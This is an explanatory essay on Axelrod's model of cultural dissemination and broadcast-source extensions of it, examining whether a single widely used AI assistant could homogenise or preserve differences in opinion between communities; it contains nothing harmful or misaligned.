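# Does Axelrod's model of cultural dissemination predict that one widely used AI assistant will erode the distinct opinions of communities?

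## Axelrod's model and when it lets cultures stay different

Axelrod's model of cultural dissemination is a computer simulation of how people come to share beliefs, habits and opinions by copying one another. The political scientist Robert Axelrod introduced it in *The Dissemination of Culture* (1997). Its best-known result is that people who only become more like their neighbours can still end up in separate groups with nothing in common. Today members of very different communities ask the same few AI assistants about politics, religion and how to live, among other things. Does the model predict that one widely used assistant will erode the opinions that set communities apart?

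One answer is that the assistant will erode differences, because it has a little in common with everybody and so reconnects groups that had stopped influencing each other. In the model, such connections eventually lead to uniformity. Another answer is that differences will survive or even grow, because some simulations that add a strong central source to the model end with more separate cultures than simulations with a weak one. Or the model may make no prediction about this, since it describes pairs of people who copy each other, and an assistant that answers each user separately is not much like a neighbour.

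Erosion here means a fall in between-community diversity, the part of the variation in opinion that comes from differences between communities rather than within them. If every community came to contain the same mix of views, a country could lose all of this diversity while its citizens still disagreed as much as before.

### The grid and the rule

Axelrod asked why differences persist if people grow more alike when they interact. Social scientists already had explanations, such as groups setting themselves apart on purpose or living too far from each other to mix. Axelrod wanted to know whether differences could last even if convergence were the only force at work. He used "culture" for anything that people pick up from one another, from styles of dress to views on policy. In *The Complexity of Cooperation*, the book that reprints the paper, he traces his interest to a school assignment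 when he was fourteen. He called the local fire station to ask about a plan to cross-train police officers and firefighters, and the man who answered told him, "I don't know much about it, but we're all against it down here."

The model puts one person on each site of a square grid, 10 by 10 in the standard case, and nobody moves. Axelrod thought of the sites as villages, but the arithmetic is the same. A person in the interior has four neighbours, to the north, east, south and west. People on the edges have three, and those in the corners have two.

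Each person's culture is a list of features, and a feature is one dimension of culture or opinion, such as religion or a view on a policy. F stands for the number of features. The value that a person holds on a feature is a trait, and q stands for the number of possible traits per feature. With F = 5 and q = 10, a culture is a string of five digits, and there are q^F = 100,000 possible cultures. At the start the computer draws every digit at random. The features are nominal, which means that two people either agree on a feature or differ, and a 3 is no closer to a 4 than to a 9. (On the metric features of some later versions, people can differ by degrees.)

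The overlap of two people is the share of features on which they hold the same trait, from 0 to 1. The computer then repeats three steps:

1. Pick a person at random, and pick one of that person's neighbours at random.
2. Work out the overlap of the two.
3. With a probability equal to the overlap, let them interact: the first person picks at random a feature on which the two differ and adopts the neighbour's trait. Otherwise nothing happens.

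Axelrod's model combines only social influence and homophily, people's tendency to interact with and become more like those who resemble them.

*Model 10*, a chapter of Mesoudi's online tutorial on simulating cultural evolution, gives an example of two neighbours. The active person has the culture 34946 and the neighbour to the west has 54064. They share only the second feature, a 4, so their overlap is 0.2. This is also the chance that, when they meet, the active person copies one of the other four features. If the active person copies the first, 34946 becomes 54946 and the overlap rises to 0.4, which makes copying twice as likely at their next meeting. If the two met only each other, they would need about 10.4 meetings on average to become identical (1/0.2 + 1/0.4 + 1/0.6 + 1/0.8).

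The same person sits on the eastern edge of the grid and has two more neighbours, 99701 to the north and 85417 to the south. Neither shares a feature with 34946. The overlap is 0, so the probability of interaction is also 0, and nothing can pass between 34946 and either neighbour until they share a feature.

Axelrod deliberately left churches, schools and mass media out of his model to see how much of culture could form without them. *Potential Extensions of Axelrod's Culture Model* (Axelrod, 1995) lists broadcasting among the possible additions, and his released code, *Full Cultural Model*, has a setting, set to zero, for the share of interactions with a broadcaster.

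### Why every run freezes

Every run eventually stops. Two neighbours can change only if their overlap is strictly between 0 and 1, because identical people have nothing left to copy and people who share nothing do not interact. Copying also never creates a new trait, so a trait that vanishes from the grid cannot return. *Axelrod's model of dissemination of culture* completes the argument by treating the model as a Markov chain (a random process whose next step depends only on its present state). The number of possible states is enormous but finite, and from each of them some sequence of copies leads to a state in which no pair can change. Because the model always has some chance of reaching such a state and cannot leave it, every run will eventually end in one.

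The model stops changing only when every pair of neighbours is identical or shares no traits, because neighbours who share some traits but not all can still influence each other. This is called a frozen state, or an absorbing state in physics papers. The grid then consists of cultural regions, which are connected groups of people with identical traits on every feature. Physics papers call these regions domains. If there is more than one region, neighbours on opposite sides of a border have no traits in common.

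Axelrod shows what happens when cultures differ only slightly, using six people in a row, four with the culture 11111 and two with 11112. He calls such near-identical cultures dialects. Change is possible only where the two dialects meet. There, either neighbor is equally likely to copy the other, so the border moves one person to the left or right. This continues until the border reaches an end of the row and one dialect is gone. Nobody in the model prefers the majority, but the larger dialect survives more often (four times in six, by the standard formula for a random walk) because the border has to move further to eliminate it.

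A border between two neighbours who share no traits can also open during a run. If one of them copies a trait from a third person that the other already has, the two now have something in common and can begin to converge. Whether a closed border survives to the end depends on how long traits keep circulating nearby, which explains most of what Axelrod found.

### What Axelrod found

*The Complexity of Cooperation* follows one run in detail, with 100 sites, five features and ten traits. By 20,000 events, each a single pass through the three steps, the sites had formed small regions of up to four or five each. After 80,000 events, four regions remained. One of them, a dialect of four sites, differed from the largest region on only one feature and soon merged into it. Neighbors across the other borders shared no traits, so the run stopped changing with three regions, two of them small. Chance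 affects the outcome a good deal. A hundred runs with the same settings had a median of three regions, but 14 percent ended with a single culture and 10 percent with more than six regions.

Axelrod then varied the number of features (F) and the number of possible traits per feature (q). The table shows the mean number of regions left at the end of a run, averaged over ten runs for each combination. The figure in brackets is the chance that two neighbours start with nothing in common, which is (1 − 1/q)^F when traits are assigned at random.

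| | 5 traits | 10 traits | 15 traits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 features | 1.0 (33%) | 3.2 (59%) | 20.0 (71%) |
| 10 features | 1.0 (11%) | 1.0 (35%) | 1.4 (50%) |
| 15 features | 1.0 (4%) | 1.0 (21%) | 1.2 (36%) |

More traits per feature mean more regions, because two people who draw from fifteen options agree less often than two who draw from five. Surprisingly, more features mean fewer regions, because each extra feature is another chance for two neighbours to have something in common, and one thing in common is enough to start them copying. Ranking the nine combinations by the bracketed figures also ranks them by the number of surviving regions. The more often neighbours start with nothing in common, the more regions survive.

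Fewer cultures survive when people interact over a longer range. When Axelrod enlarged the neighbourhood from four people to eight and then twelve, the number of regions, averaged over the nine combinations, fell from 3.4 to 2.5 to 1.5. Someone with twelve neighbours is more likely to have at least one they can interact with. Stivala and Keeler (2016), in *Another phase transition in the Axelrod model*, extended the range much further and found that, for a given number of traits, the fall happens abruptly at a critical radius. Many cultures survive below that radius, but above it one culture takes over nearly the whole grid.

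The extreme case is a population in which anyone can meet anyone. In *Aligning Simulation Models*, Axtell, Axelrod and colleagues (1996) paired 100 people at random regardless of location, using the same five features and fifteen traits that had produced 20 regions on the grid. All ten runs ended in a single culture. When they raised the number of traits to thirty, three of ten runs still ended with two or three cultures, because groups that share no traits cannot influence each other even when they meet. Stivala and Keeler's claim that difference cannot persist in a fully mixed population is therefore slightly too strong.

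As the grid gets larger, the number of regions first rises and then falls, which surprised Axelrod so much that he at first suspected a programming error. With five features and fifteen traits, the number peaks at about 23 on a 12 by 12 grid, then falls to about six at 50 by 50 and about two at 100 by 100. Small grids have no room for many regions. Large grids have room, but they take much longer to stop changing. Each site goes through about 10,000 events on a 32 by 32 grid and more than 100,000 on a 100 by 100 grid. Traits keep spreading during that time, and almost every closed border eventually reopens because the neighbours on either side come to share a trait.

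Replication counted against the hypothesis that Axelrod's results came from an error. Axtell and colleagues rebuilt his rule inside Sugarscape, someone else's larger simulation, and found no statistically significant difference from his results in eleven of twelve comparisons. In the twelfth, on a 20 by 20 grid, they got about 9 regions where Axelrod had about 16. They traced the gap to the order of turns. Sugarscape gave everyone exactly one turn per round, while Axelrod drew a new person at random each time. When they used Axelrod's method, the gap closed. The results are therefore reliable as facts about the model, though the exact counts can depend on details that aren't part of any theory of culture.

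Axelrod found one relevant study of territory, on languages in the Solomon Islands, and its results were the opposite of what the model predicts. Islands under 100 square miles had a single language, and larger ones had about one more for every additional 190 square miles. He pointed out that languages on large islands drift apart and that large islands have more varied surroundings, and the model includes neither effect. This is a fair reply, but the model's most distinctive prediction still failed the only field comparison in the original paper.

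### What "sparse" and "dissimilar" mean

In Axelrod's model, differences between neighbors last only if the neighbors have no traits in common, which stops them from interacting at all. A common summary, that diversity survives when interaction is sparse or traits are dissimilar, understates this condition.

"Sparse" is right only in the sense that each person has few neighbours, not that people seldom meet. If everyone meets half as often, the same events take twice as long and lead to the same frozen state. Rare contact between two groups does not protect them either if they share any traits, because neighbours across the border can keep influencing each other until they agree on every trait or share none. Axtell and colleagues say that several cultures can last only if the probability of interaction between completely different people is "literally zero". If that probability is even slightly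 higher, or if traits occasionally change at random (later papers call both of these noise), the long-run outcome in their account is one culture.

"Dissimilar" likewise has to mean that two neighbours disagree on every feature. Two people who disagree on nine features out of ten have an overlap of 0.1, so they will interact about once in ten meetings, and each interaction makes the next more likely. They are very different by everyday standards, but in the model that doesn't stop them from becoming more alike. How far apart their views are on a given issue doesn't matter either, because two values of a nominal feature can only be the same or different.

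Axelrod's model is hard to apply because its prediction depends on the number of features, and nobody can count the features of a real society. Many pairs of people will have nothing in common if an analyst describes them by their answers to five questions, but hardly any will if the analyst asks the same people fifty. The model is then more likely to predict lasting difference from the first description and uniformity from the second, though the people have not changed. If the list includes language, food, technology and manners, very few neighbouring communities have an overlap of exactly zero. Zero overlap is easier to find if the list contains only contested opinions, or if "zero overlap" is taken to mean something looser, such as a refusal to listen to people from the other side. Axelrod's results do not settle which reading to use, so whoever applies the model has to choose.

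### Two regimes and the threshold between them

Axelrod's grids were mostly small. In 2000, the physicists Castellano, Marsili and Vespignani reported simulations on grids of up to 150 by 150 in *Nonequilibrium phase transition in a model for social influence*. They measured how much of the grid the largest region covers once a run has frozen. With ten features, the largest region covered nearly the whole grid until q reached a critical value, and almost none of it above that value. The drop was steeper on larger grids. Physicists call such an abrupt change a phase transition, like the boiling of water.

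In the model, copying makes cultural regions grow, while the random start scatters closed borders over the grid that block copying. When q is below the critical value, enough borders are open for copying to continue for a very long time, proportional to the number of sites, and one culture spreads over nearly the whole grid. Above that value, so few neighbours have anything in common that copying stops early, whatever the size of the grid, and the population stays divided into separate cultural regions.

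For F = 10 the threshold lies near q = 55, an estimate from *Nonequilibrium transitions in complex networks*, by Klemm, Eguíluz and colleagues. González-Avella, Cosenza and Tucci cite that estimate in *Nonequilibrium transition induced by mass media in a model for social influence* and get 54 by extrapolating from their own simulations. With fewer features the threshold is much lower. For F = 2, *Non-equilibrium phase transition and cultural drift in the continuous-trait Axelrod model* (2025) places it between q = 5 and q = 6. The largest region covers about 40 percent of the grid at q = 5 and a vanishing share at q = 6.

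Castellano and colleagues give a threshold of about 300 for ten features, much higher than 55, because they draw the starting traits differently. In Axelrod's version all q traits are equally likely. Castellano and colleagues draw them from a Poisson distribution with mean q, in which values near the mean are common and values far from it are rare, so people agree more often than the size of q suggests. At q = 300, two people hold the same trait on a given feature with a probability of about 1 in 61 (roughly 1 divided by the square root of 4πq). With 55 equally likely traits the probability is 1 in 55, so the two thresholds correspond to nearly the same rate of initial agreement.

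The threshold changes how Axelrod's own results should be read. *Culture-area relation in Axelrod's model for culture dissemination* (2009) found that the number of cultures falls on large territories only when there are at least three features and q is below the critical value. Otherwise, the number rises with territory size up to a maximum. Axelrod's most diverse setting, with five features and fifteen traits, clearly shows this fall, so it must belong to the uniform regime. Its 20 regions survived only because a 10 by 10 grid freezes before one culture has time to take over.

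The multicultural regime looks little like a map of communities, because the regions above the threshold are tiny. Lanchier (2012), in *The Axelrod model for the dissemination of culture revisited*, proved bounds on the average region size for people standing in a line instead of on a grid. With five features and twenty traits, the average region contains at most 1.4 people, so most people share their full culture with nobody next to them. *Diversity in Axelrod's social adaptation model* (2025) uses a measure of diversity that peaks at the threshold and is lowest deep inside either regime, and concludes that multiculturalism and cultural diversity are different things. Sizeable groups whose members are alike but differ from the next group seem to come from small populations or values of q close to the threshold.

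The threshold depends on who can interact with whom. Stivala and Keeler found that a wider neighbourhood raises the critical q, so a society needs more options per feature to stay divided. San Miguel, Eguíluz and colleagues report the same effect in *Binary and Multivariate Stochastic Models of Consensus Formation* for grids with a few random long-distance links. Klemm and colleagues found that in networks where some people have very many connections, the multicultural regime disappears as the population grows, unless the network's structure keeps most people many steps apart.

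Anyone who adds an outside influence to the model therefore has to say whether the society starts above or below the threshold. A society below the threshold would have become uniform anyway, but the influence can change which culture wins, how fast it wins, or whether the society becomes uniform at all. If the society starts above the threshold, it would have frozen in fragments, and the influence might join some of them together. Later work on broadcast sources, which present one fixed list of traits to everyone, gives different results in the two cases.

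San Miguel and colleagues note that the threshold is defined only for a population whose traits start out random. In communities with a history, members already resemble each other. Two large blocs, each uniform and sharing no traits with the other, are frozen from the start even if q, the number of options per feature, is only 2. If the two blocs instead agree on a single feature, everyone on the grid holds the same trait on that feature, and no one can ever copy a different one. Neighbors then always have some overlap, so the only possible frozen state is a single culture, however large q is. For existing communities, the outcome depends on whether they have anything in common across their borders, and hardly at all on q.

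## The case that the model predicts erosion

In Axelrod's model, two communities that share no traits stay different only while nothing else connects them. If members of both start to consult the same assistant, and it has something in common with each community, it connects them even if they never meet, so their differences should disappear. This argument requires only that the assistant has some influence on everyone and that its answers stay the same however its users change. It applies even if the assistant isn't especially persuasive and people don't consult it very often.

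Later versions of the model represent such an influence as a broadcast source, which has a fixed list of traits, called the message, and never copies anyone. Each time the computer picks a person, that person interacts with the source with probability p, called the broadcast strength, and otherwise with a neighbour. In the simplest version, people treat the source like any other neighbour, so the chance that they copy a trait from it equals their overlap with the message.

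### Two communities and one message

This example applies these rules by hand and does not come from a published simulation. Suppose there are five features and the message is 11111. Everyone in community A has the culture 12222, everyone in community B has 33133, and nobody in A has a neighbour in B. The two communities share no traits with each other, but A matches the message only on the first feature and B only on the third.

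A member of A who consults the source has an overlap of 0.2 with it, so she has one chance in five of copying one of the other four traits. If she copies the fourth, she becomes 12212. She may then copy the old trait back from a neighbour, or a neighbour may copy the new one from her. These are equally likely, so on average the neighbours' influence favours neither trait, while the source's influence always favours its own.

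Members of A always keep the 1 on their first feature, because everyone they can copy from, including the source, also has a 1 there. Every member's overlap with the message therefore stays at 0.2 or more. Any member who differs from the message can still copy from it, so the only frozen state for A is 11111. The same reasoning applies to the third feature in B, so B also ends at 11111. The communities become identical although no member of one has ever met a member of the other.

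The broadcast strength affects how long this takes but not the outcome. Someone who listened only to the source would need about 10.4 consultations on average, the same as for two neighbours who meet only each other. If A and B shared a border, the outcome would no longer be certain. A member of A who had picked up the message's third trait would have something in common with B, and could then copy B's 3 on the first feature and lose the trait that had been safe.

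If everyone in a community C has the culture 44444, its members have an overlap of 0 with the message and an overlap of 1 with each other, so nothing can change, even if 99 percent of their interactions are with the source. The argument for erosion therefore holds only if the assistant shares at least one trait with every community.

As with neighbouring communities, a longer list of features makes this more likely. With fifteen traits per feature, a message and a community's culture picked at random have nothing in common 71 percent of the time if there are five features, but only 3 percent if there are fifty. People ask assistants about recipes, grammar and back pain as well as abortion, and it's hard to think of a community that would disagree with an assistant about all of it. But the argument then depends on Axelrod's rule that any shared trait opens every other feature to influence,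 so that agreeing with an assistant about back pain makes people more likely to adopt its view of abortion. That is one of the easier assumptions to doubt.

### Small departures from complete separation

Community C is safe only if its separation is perfect. In *What sustains stable cultural diversity and what undermines it?*, Flache and Macy (2006) measured how much diversity survives when separation is slightly imperfect. They started from the most diverse of Axelrod's standard settings, a 10 by 10 grid with five features and fifteen traits, and got an average of 19.55 regions over 100 runs, close to Axelrod's 20. Then they changed one assumption at a time.

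| Change to the baseline | Mean number of regions at the end |
|---|---|
| None | 19.55 |
| Random trait changes at a rate of 0.001 | 1.55 |
| Neighbours who share nothing interact with probability 0.001 | 1.11 |
| One of the five features is metric | 1.00 |

In the second row, the computer gives a random person a random trait on a random feature about once in every thousand steps. Most of these changes soon vanish, but occasionally one gives two people on opposite sides of a closed border a trait in common, and copying starts again. Flache and Macy ran this version 20 times, for up to ten million steps each, and most of the diversity disappeared.

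In the third row, neighbours with nothing in common influence each other once in a thousand meetings, and no new traits appear. Change can then stop only when a single culture remains. The average is above 1 only because some runs had not reached that point after ten million steps.

Either kind of noise would let the message influence community C. With fifteen traits per feature, about one random change in fifteen gives a member of C the message's trait on that feature, raising that person's overlap with the source to 0.2. The trait may well die out before it spreads, but later changes can introduce it again. Rare contact is closer to what an assistant might do, because it means people occasionally take a suggestion from a source they otherwise disagree with on everything.

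However, none of these runs included a source, and the culture that took over was always one that had formed on the grid. The runs are good evidence that closed borders in the model are fragile, but we can't infer from them which culture would take over if an assistant were present.

### Opinions that differ by degree

The last row of the table matters most for opinions, because people can differ by degrees on a metric feature. To calculate agreement on a metric feature, Flache and Macy divide the distance between two people's traits by the largest possible distance, then subtract the result from 1. If the traits run from 0 to 14, the agreement between people at 3 and 9 is 1 − 6/14, or about 0.57. On a nominal feature, their agreement would be zero.

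If one of the five features is metric, two people have zero overlap only if they stand at opposite ends of that scale and differ on all four other features. Two neighbours with random traits have about a 0.7 percent chance of zero overlap in this case, compared with 71 percent when all five features are nominal. Closed borders are then so rare that all 100 runs ended in a single culture, without any noise.

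Adding more nominal features did not preserve diversity when even one feature was metric. Flache and Macy tested fifty features with 150 traits each and found that an average of 15.8 regions remained when every feature was nominal, but the grid always became uniform when one was metric.

Many opinions are a matter of degree, such as how high taxes should be, how many immigrants a country should admit, or how strictly people should keep a religious rule. Flache and Macy give the example of how much people like jazz. *Non-equilibrium phase transition and cultural drift in the continuous-trait Axelrod model* makes the same point about beliefs and economic investments. Other features, such as the language people speak at home, are nominal. But any realistic list of a community's opinions will include at least one that is metric, and one was enough in these simulations.

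This result depends on people responding to very slight similarities. Two people who disagree about everything else, and are almost at opposite ends of the one metric scale, still have a small chance of influencing each other. Many models of opinion instead assume bounded confidence, which means that people ignore anyone whose views are too far from their own. This assumption brings back the complete separation that metric features had removed.

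Flache and Macy tested this with one metric feature out of five. Without noise, an average of 35.15 regions survived when people ignored only those who differed from them by more than 80 percent of the maximum. When the limit was 90 percent, the grid became uniform. Noise made diversity much harder to sustain. With random trait changes, some diversity survived only if the limit was lowered to about 65 percent. With rare contact between people who differed by more than the limit, it had to be lowered to 25 percent, and even those runs were still moving toward uniformity when they ended. If all five features were metric, the limit had to be about 30 percent even without noise.

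The paper concludes that, with both noise and metric opinions, diversity needs limits that are "implausibly narrow". This seems right for the noisy versions but too strong for the version without noise. Two people picked at random from a metric opinion scale differ by about a third of the maximum on average, so a limit of 30 percent means ignoring people who are about as different from oneself as a random stranger. People could plausibly treat political or religious opponents this way.

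De Sanctis and Galla (2007), in *Effects of noise and confidence thresholds in nominal and metric Axelrod dynamics*, extended the analysis of Flache and Macy and found a similar limit. They made every feature metric and found that grids of 400 people changed from divided to uniform when the limit rose past about 0.4 of the maximum distance. By their measure, which squares differences before averaging them, two random people are about 0.41 apart. The result was much the same when people compromised on the average of their opinions instead of one copying the other. For nominal features, the paper required people to share more than one, two or three traits out of ten to interact. Grids then stayed divided at lower values of q, but the model otherwise behaved as before.

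Bounded confidence would protect a community less from an assistant with middling opinions than from another community. Someone in the middle of a scale is at most half its length from anyone else and a quarter of its length away on average, while two random people are on average a third of its length apart. Many people would therefore find the assistant close enough to take seriously even if they ignored most members of other communities. Those with extreme opinions on most questions would still ignore it.

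### A source that reaches everyone

*Effects of Mass Media and Cultural Drift* (Mazzitello, Candia and Dossetti, 2007) changed the rule for the source so that it can influence everyone. The paper sets a person's overlap with the message at (matches + 1)/(F + 1), where matches is the number of features on which the two agree. In the example with five features, this raises the overlap between members of C and the message from 0 to 1/6. Someone in C who listened only to the source would adopt the whole message after 13.7 consultations on average, whereas under the simpler rule they never would.

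This means that, without noise, the only frozen state is one in which everybody is identical to the message, because anyone who differs from it can always copy another of its traits. The outcome is the same however many communities there were at the start and however little they had in common.

The simulations of Mazzitello and colleagues include noise, so uniformity can break up again. They used a 50 by 50 grid with ten features and forty traits. At a noise rate of 0.001, the grid stayed fragmented if the source was absent or weak, but with a strong enough source, a majority of people shared a single culture identical to the source's message. At noise rates of 0.0001 or less, the grid became uniform even without a source, so the source only determined which culture people shared. Very high noise could break up the uniformity, but the stronger the source, the more noise this took.

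Mazzitello and colleagues also compared the model with the number of vasectomies per month at a clinic in São Paulo before, during and after an advertising campaign. Simulated agreement with the message and the number of vasectomies both rose during the campaign and fell afterwards. This is weak support, because they chose the parameters and the time scale (500 rounds of the simulation to a month) themselves, and almost any model in which advertising works for a while would produce the same pattern.

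The most important question is whether the extra 1 in the rule is justified. Sources without it cannot influence people who share nothing with them, and they can produce the opposite result. Rodríguez, del Castillo-Mussot and Vázquez (2008), in *Induced cultural globalization by an external vector field*, defend a similar rule on the ground that mass media deliberately offer something for every taste, from news to soap operas. The case for an assistant seems at least as good, because it replies in the user's language to a question the user chose to ask, which gives every exchange some common ground. But the rule assumes that this common ground works like a shared opinion, and that assumption leads almost automatically to uniformity.

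Unlike most real media, an assistant also has users in many communities at once. In *Mass Media Influence Spreading in Social Networks with Community Structure*, Candia and Mazzitello (2008) modeled a media source that sent its message to only one of two communities. Each community had 1,250 members, with about four links per member within the community. The second community kept its own culture, however strong the source was, unless at least about eight links in total connected the two. With more links than that and little noise, both communities adopted the message even when the source accounted for only one interaction in a thousand. An assistant that people in both communities consult would not depend on those links to reach the second.

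A source that never changes also has an advantage far beyond its size, because influence between ordinary people runs in both directions and tends to cancel out. De Sanctis and Galla simulated 400 people, 5 percent of whom held extreme opinions and listened to almost nobody, while the rest were fairly open-minded. This small group could pull the whole population to its end of the scale. Without the group, the average opinion could end up anywhere.

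People may distrust the source, so Rodríguez and colleagues gave it a confidence value between 0 and 1. A person about to pick up one of the message's traits, from the source or from a neighbour, does so with a probability equal to the confidence. A person about to give one up does so with a probability of 1 minus the confidence. On a 30 by 30 grid with four features, the message kept spreading when confidence was above a sharp threshold of about 0.4, and with enough confidence everyone adopted it. Below the threshold, the message's traits spread at first and then declined.

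The threshold varied only between about 0.39 and 0.42 as the source's common ground with everyone changed, although each of these estimates rests on single runs. A threshold slightly under one half makes sense because, at a confidence of exactly 0.5, copying between neighbours favours neither the message's traits nor the others, and the source's direct influence can make up for a small deficit.

Distrust did not always protect diversity. At a confidence of 0.15, and with the source's common ground set to the equivalent of one extra shared feature, the grid became uniform even for values of q at which it would otherwise have stayed divided. The culture that took over had no traits in common with the message. Rodríguez and colleagues call this "negative publicity" and compare it to people uniting against a message they reject. A simpler explanation may be that the source repeatedly spreads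 the same traits among people who otherwise share nothing. Those people can then influence each other, and they continue to do so after dropping the message's traits.

There was an exception when the common ground was close to zero and confidence was high. People who already agreed with part of the message adopted the rest so quickly that they had nothing left in common with everyone else, and the grid broke up into separate groups.

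### Why communities have not merged already

If one metric opinion or a little noise is enough to remove all differences, communities should have come to agree long before anyone built an AI assistant. Flache and Macy admit that the survival of diversity remains a puzzle for models of this kind. This is a problem for the case for erosion too, because whatever has kept communities distinct so far might also protect them from an assistant.

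People may move away from those they dislike as well as towards those they resemble. In *Small Worlds and Cultural Polarization*, Flache and Macy (2011) simulated 100 people in twenty separate groups of five, with two opinions each, measured on a numerical scale. They then added about 29 random links between groups. They measured polarization from 0, for complete agreement, to about 1, for two equal and completely opposed camps. When influence only drew people together, the links reduced polarization from about 0.03 to 0.01. When people also moved away from anyone who differed from them by more than half the maximum difference, the same links increased it from about 0.23 to 0.5.

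Repulsion therefore undermines the prediction that everyone will come to agree, but it less clearly preserves differences between communities. In the run that Flache and Macy describe in detail, nineteen of the twenty groups polarized, and most people joined one of the same two camps. Much of the disagreement was then within groups instead of between them, which is compatible with communities becoming less distinct from one another.

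Another answer is that merging takes a very long time. In the runs with random trait changes, Flache and Macy found that a pattern of separate cultures typically lasted 100,000 steps or more. On a grid of 100 people, that is about 1,000 turns each. A turn has no set length in the model. If each person's turn stands for a weekly conversation that might change somebody's mind, 1,000 turns take about 19 years, and the ten million steps of the longest runs take nearly 2,000 years. A prediction about the frozen state may therefore have little bearing on what happens within a lifetime.

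In *Global culture* (2003), Klemm, Eguíluz and colleagues ran the model on a grid of 10,000 people until nothing changed any more. They then changed one trait at random, let the grid settle again, and repeated this many times. A single culture eventually took over, even though the number of traits was high enough for the grid to stay divided without these random changes.

The outcome is different when changes arrive continually. Klemm and colleagues estimate that in a uniform population of N people, a single random change takes about N ln N steps on average to die out or take over. If changes are rarer than that, the population has time to become uniform again after each one. If they are more frequent, they accumulate and the population stays disordered. The dividing line is therefore a noise rate of roughly 1/(N ln N) per step:

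| Population | Noise must be rarer than about |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 change in 460 steps |
| 2,500 | 1 change in 20,000 steps |
| 1,000,000 | 1 change in 14 million steps |

The rate that Flache and Macy used, one change in a thousand steps, is low enough to make 100 people uniform but far too high for 2,500. The review *Statistical physics of social dynamics* (2007) concludes that in an infinitely large population, any amount of such random change leads to disorder. Similarly, *Non-equilibrium phase transition and cultural drift in the continuous-trait Axelrod model* found that errors in copying continuous traits help one culture to dominate small grids, but it concludes that large societies are very unlikely to converge completely. Random trait changes therefore give little reason to expect uniformity in a whole country.

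The disordered state also gives little reason to expect distinct communities. Klemm and colleagues describe it as constantly changing, as noise keeps creating new differences. Because noise introduces every trait equally often, two large communities would contain much the same shifting mixture of views. Individuals would differ, but knowing someone's community would tell you little about their opinions.

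Rare contact between dissimilar people has a more consistent effect because it adds no new traits. De Sanctis and Galla found that such contact made grids become uniform much faster. It hardly changed how much random trait change the grids could absorb, which still depended on N ln N.

A source that reaches everyone largely avoids the delay caused by a large population. When people copy only their neighbours, a culture has to spread from person to person, which takes longer the more people there are. A source acts on everyone at once. If one interaction in a hundred is with the source, the 10.4 consultations from the example with communities A and B take about 1,000 turns per person, whether the community has a hundred members or a hundred million.

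A rough calculation using the rule of Mazzitello and colleagues shows that the same holds for noise. It assumes ten features, one interaction in a hundred with the source, and one random change per thousand turns for each person. Someone who has lost one of the message's traits gets it back from the source after about 110 turns on average, and copying between neighbours spreads such deviations about as often as it removes them. Roughly one person in nine would then differ from the message on at least one feature at any moment, regardless of population size. In Candia and Mazzitello's simulations, an even weaker source was enough to bring larger networks to agreement on the message.

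Population size matters again if people respond to several others at once. Rodríguez and Moreno (2010), in *Effects of Mass Media action on the Axelrod Model with Social Influence*, found that a source which reaches everyone still pushes such a population towards uniformity, but larger populations keep more cultures.

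## The case that the model predicts surviving or growing difference

A source is almost certain to make everyone alike only if it has something in common with everybody. Most simulations instead treat the source like any other neighbour, so someone who shares no trait with its message can never copy from it directly, however large the broadcast strength (p). Under this rule, a strong source often leaves more cultures on the grid than a weak one, and sometimes more than no source at all. This result is the main support for the view that an assistant could leave communities distinct or even drive them apart, though no one published a simple explanation of the result for ten years.

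### A source that repeats the majority

Shibanai, Yasuno and Ishiguro (2001), in *Effects of global information feedback on diversity*, were the first to add such a source. On each feature, its message held whichever trait was most common in the whole population at that point in the run, so it represented a person's idea of what most people think. They also simulated a filter, in which neighbours had influence only when the trait they offered was the most common one. In both versions the grid froze earlier and kept more cultures. Shibanai and colleagues suggested that news about the wider society supports local minorities.

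González-Avella, Eguíluz and colleagues (2007), in *Information feedback and mass media effects in cultural dynamics*, quote an earlier study's conclusion that mass media "would rather contribute to creating differences in the long run", and point out that it rests on a single value of q, the number of possible traits per feature. At that value, the grid would have become uniform without a source. When they repeated the simulations with five features and ten possible traits for each, a very weak source still left the grid uniform, and only a stronger one left many cultures. The filter, which resembles someone checking a friend's opinion with an assistant and dropping it if the assistant disagrees, had a similar but smaller effect.

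Language models learn from huge quantities of text, so they may well repeat whatever people say most often. Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Large Language Models for Simulating User Responses in Surveys*, asked models to answer survey questions as particular kinds of people would. The models tended to keep the same viewpoint whatever the person's demographic details. *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man* (2025) found that models consistently overestimate how common a group's main opinion is and often omit minority views. The source in the 2001 simulations similarly presents only the most popular trait on each feature.

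An assistant only partly resembles the simulated message. The most common opinion in its training text may not be the most common among its users, because some people write far more than others. The simulated message also changes whenever the majority opinion does, while an assistant's opinions change mainly when its developer releases a new version.

Peres and Fontanari (2012), in *Revisiting the effect of external fields in Axelrod's model of social dynamics*, found that in simulations of large populations, a message that follows the majority leaves as many regions as a random message that never changes. This is because all traits are about equally common at the start, so hardly more people hold the majority trait than any other. Real opinions are usually spread less evenly.

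### Why a strong source can have less effect than a weak one

In 2005, González-Avella and colleagues simulated a message that never changes, on a 50 by 50 grid with ten features and 35 traits. Without the message, such a grid becomes uniform, and any culture can take over. When the probability p that an interaction was with the message was 0.005, everyone ended up with the message's culture. Above a p of about 0.05, the grid stayed divided, and the number of regions grew as p rose. Some regions still matched the message, but they became smaller. The message therefore spread further when people consulted it once in 200 interactions than when they consulted it once in ten.

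Their explanation is that a strong source converts people too quickly. Suppose the message is 11111, Anna has the culture 12333, and her neighbour Ben has 42444. Anna shares one trait with the message and another with Ben, but Ben shares none with the message. The source can influence Ben only after he copies a 1 from someone like Anna.

If the source is weak, Anna and Ben will meet many times before she has changed much, so he has a good chance of copying a 1 from her. If the source is strong, Anna is likely to become 11111 before he copies one, losing the 2 she shared with him. They then have nothing in common, so neither Anna nor the source can influence him.

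The timing of the runs fits this account. Grids that ended up divided froze much sooner than those that ended up matching the message. In the uniform runs, each doubling of p, the strength of the source, roughly halved the time to freeze.

The threshold is less certain. Peres and Fontanari (2009), in *Mass media destabilizes the cultural homogeneous regime in Axelrod's model*, ran the model on grids of up to 3,000 by 3,000 (nine million people), with five features and five traits. On small grids, they also seemed to find a threshold at a p of about 0.03. But at p = 0.01, well below that threshold, only grids of up to about 600 by 600 became uniform, while grids larger than 1,000 by 1,000 did not.

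They estimated that a very large population ends up with about 260 × p^4.38 regions per person. At p = 0.01, this is one region for every 2.2 million people, so a grid of 2,500 people would almost never contain a second one. At p = 0.05, it is one for every 1,900 people. The threshold was a side effect of using small grids, and in a large enough population even a very weak source leaves some people in a separate region. They tested only this one combination of features and traits, but saw no reason to expect others to behave differently.

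### People the source cannot reach

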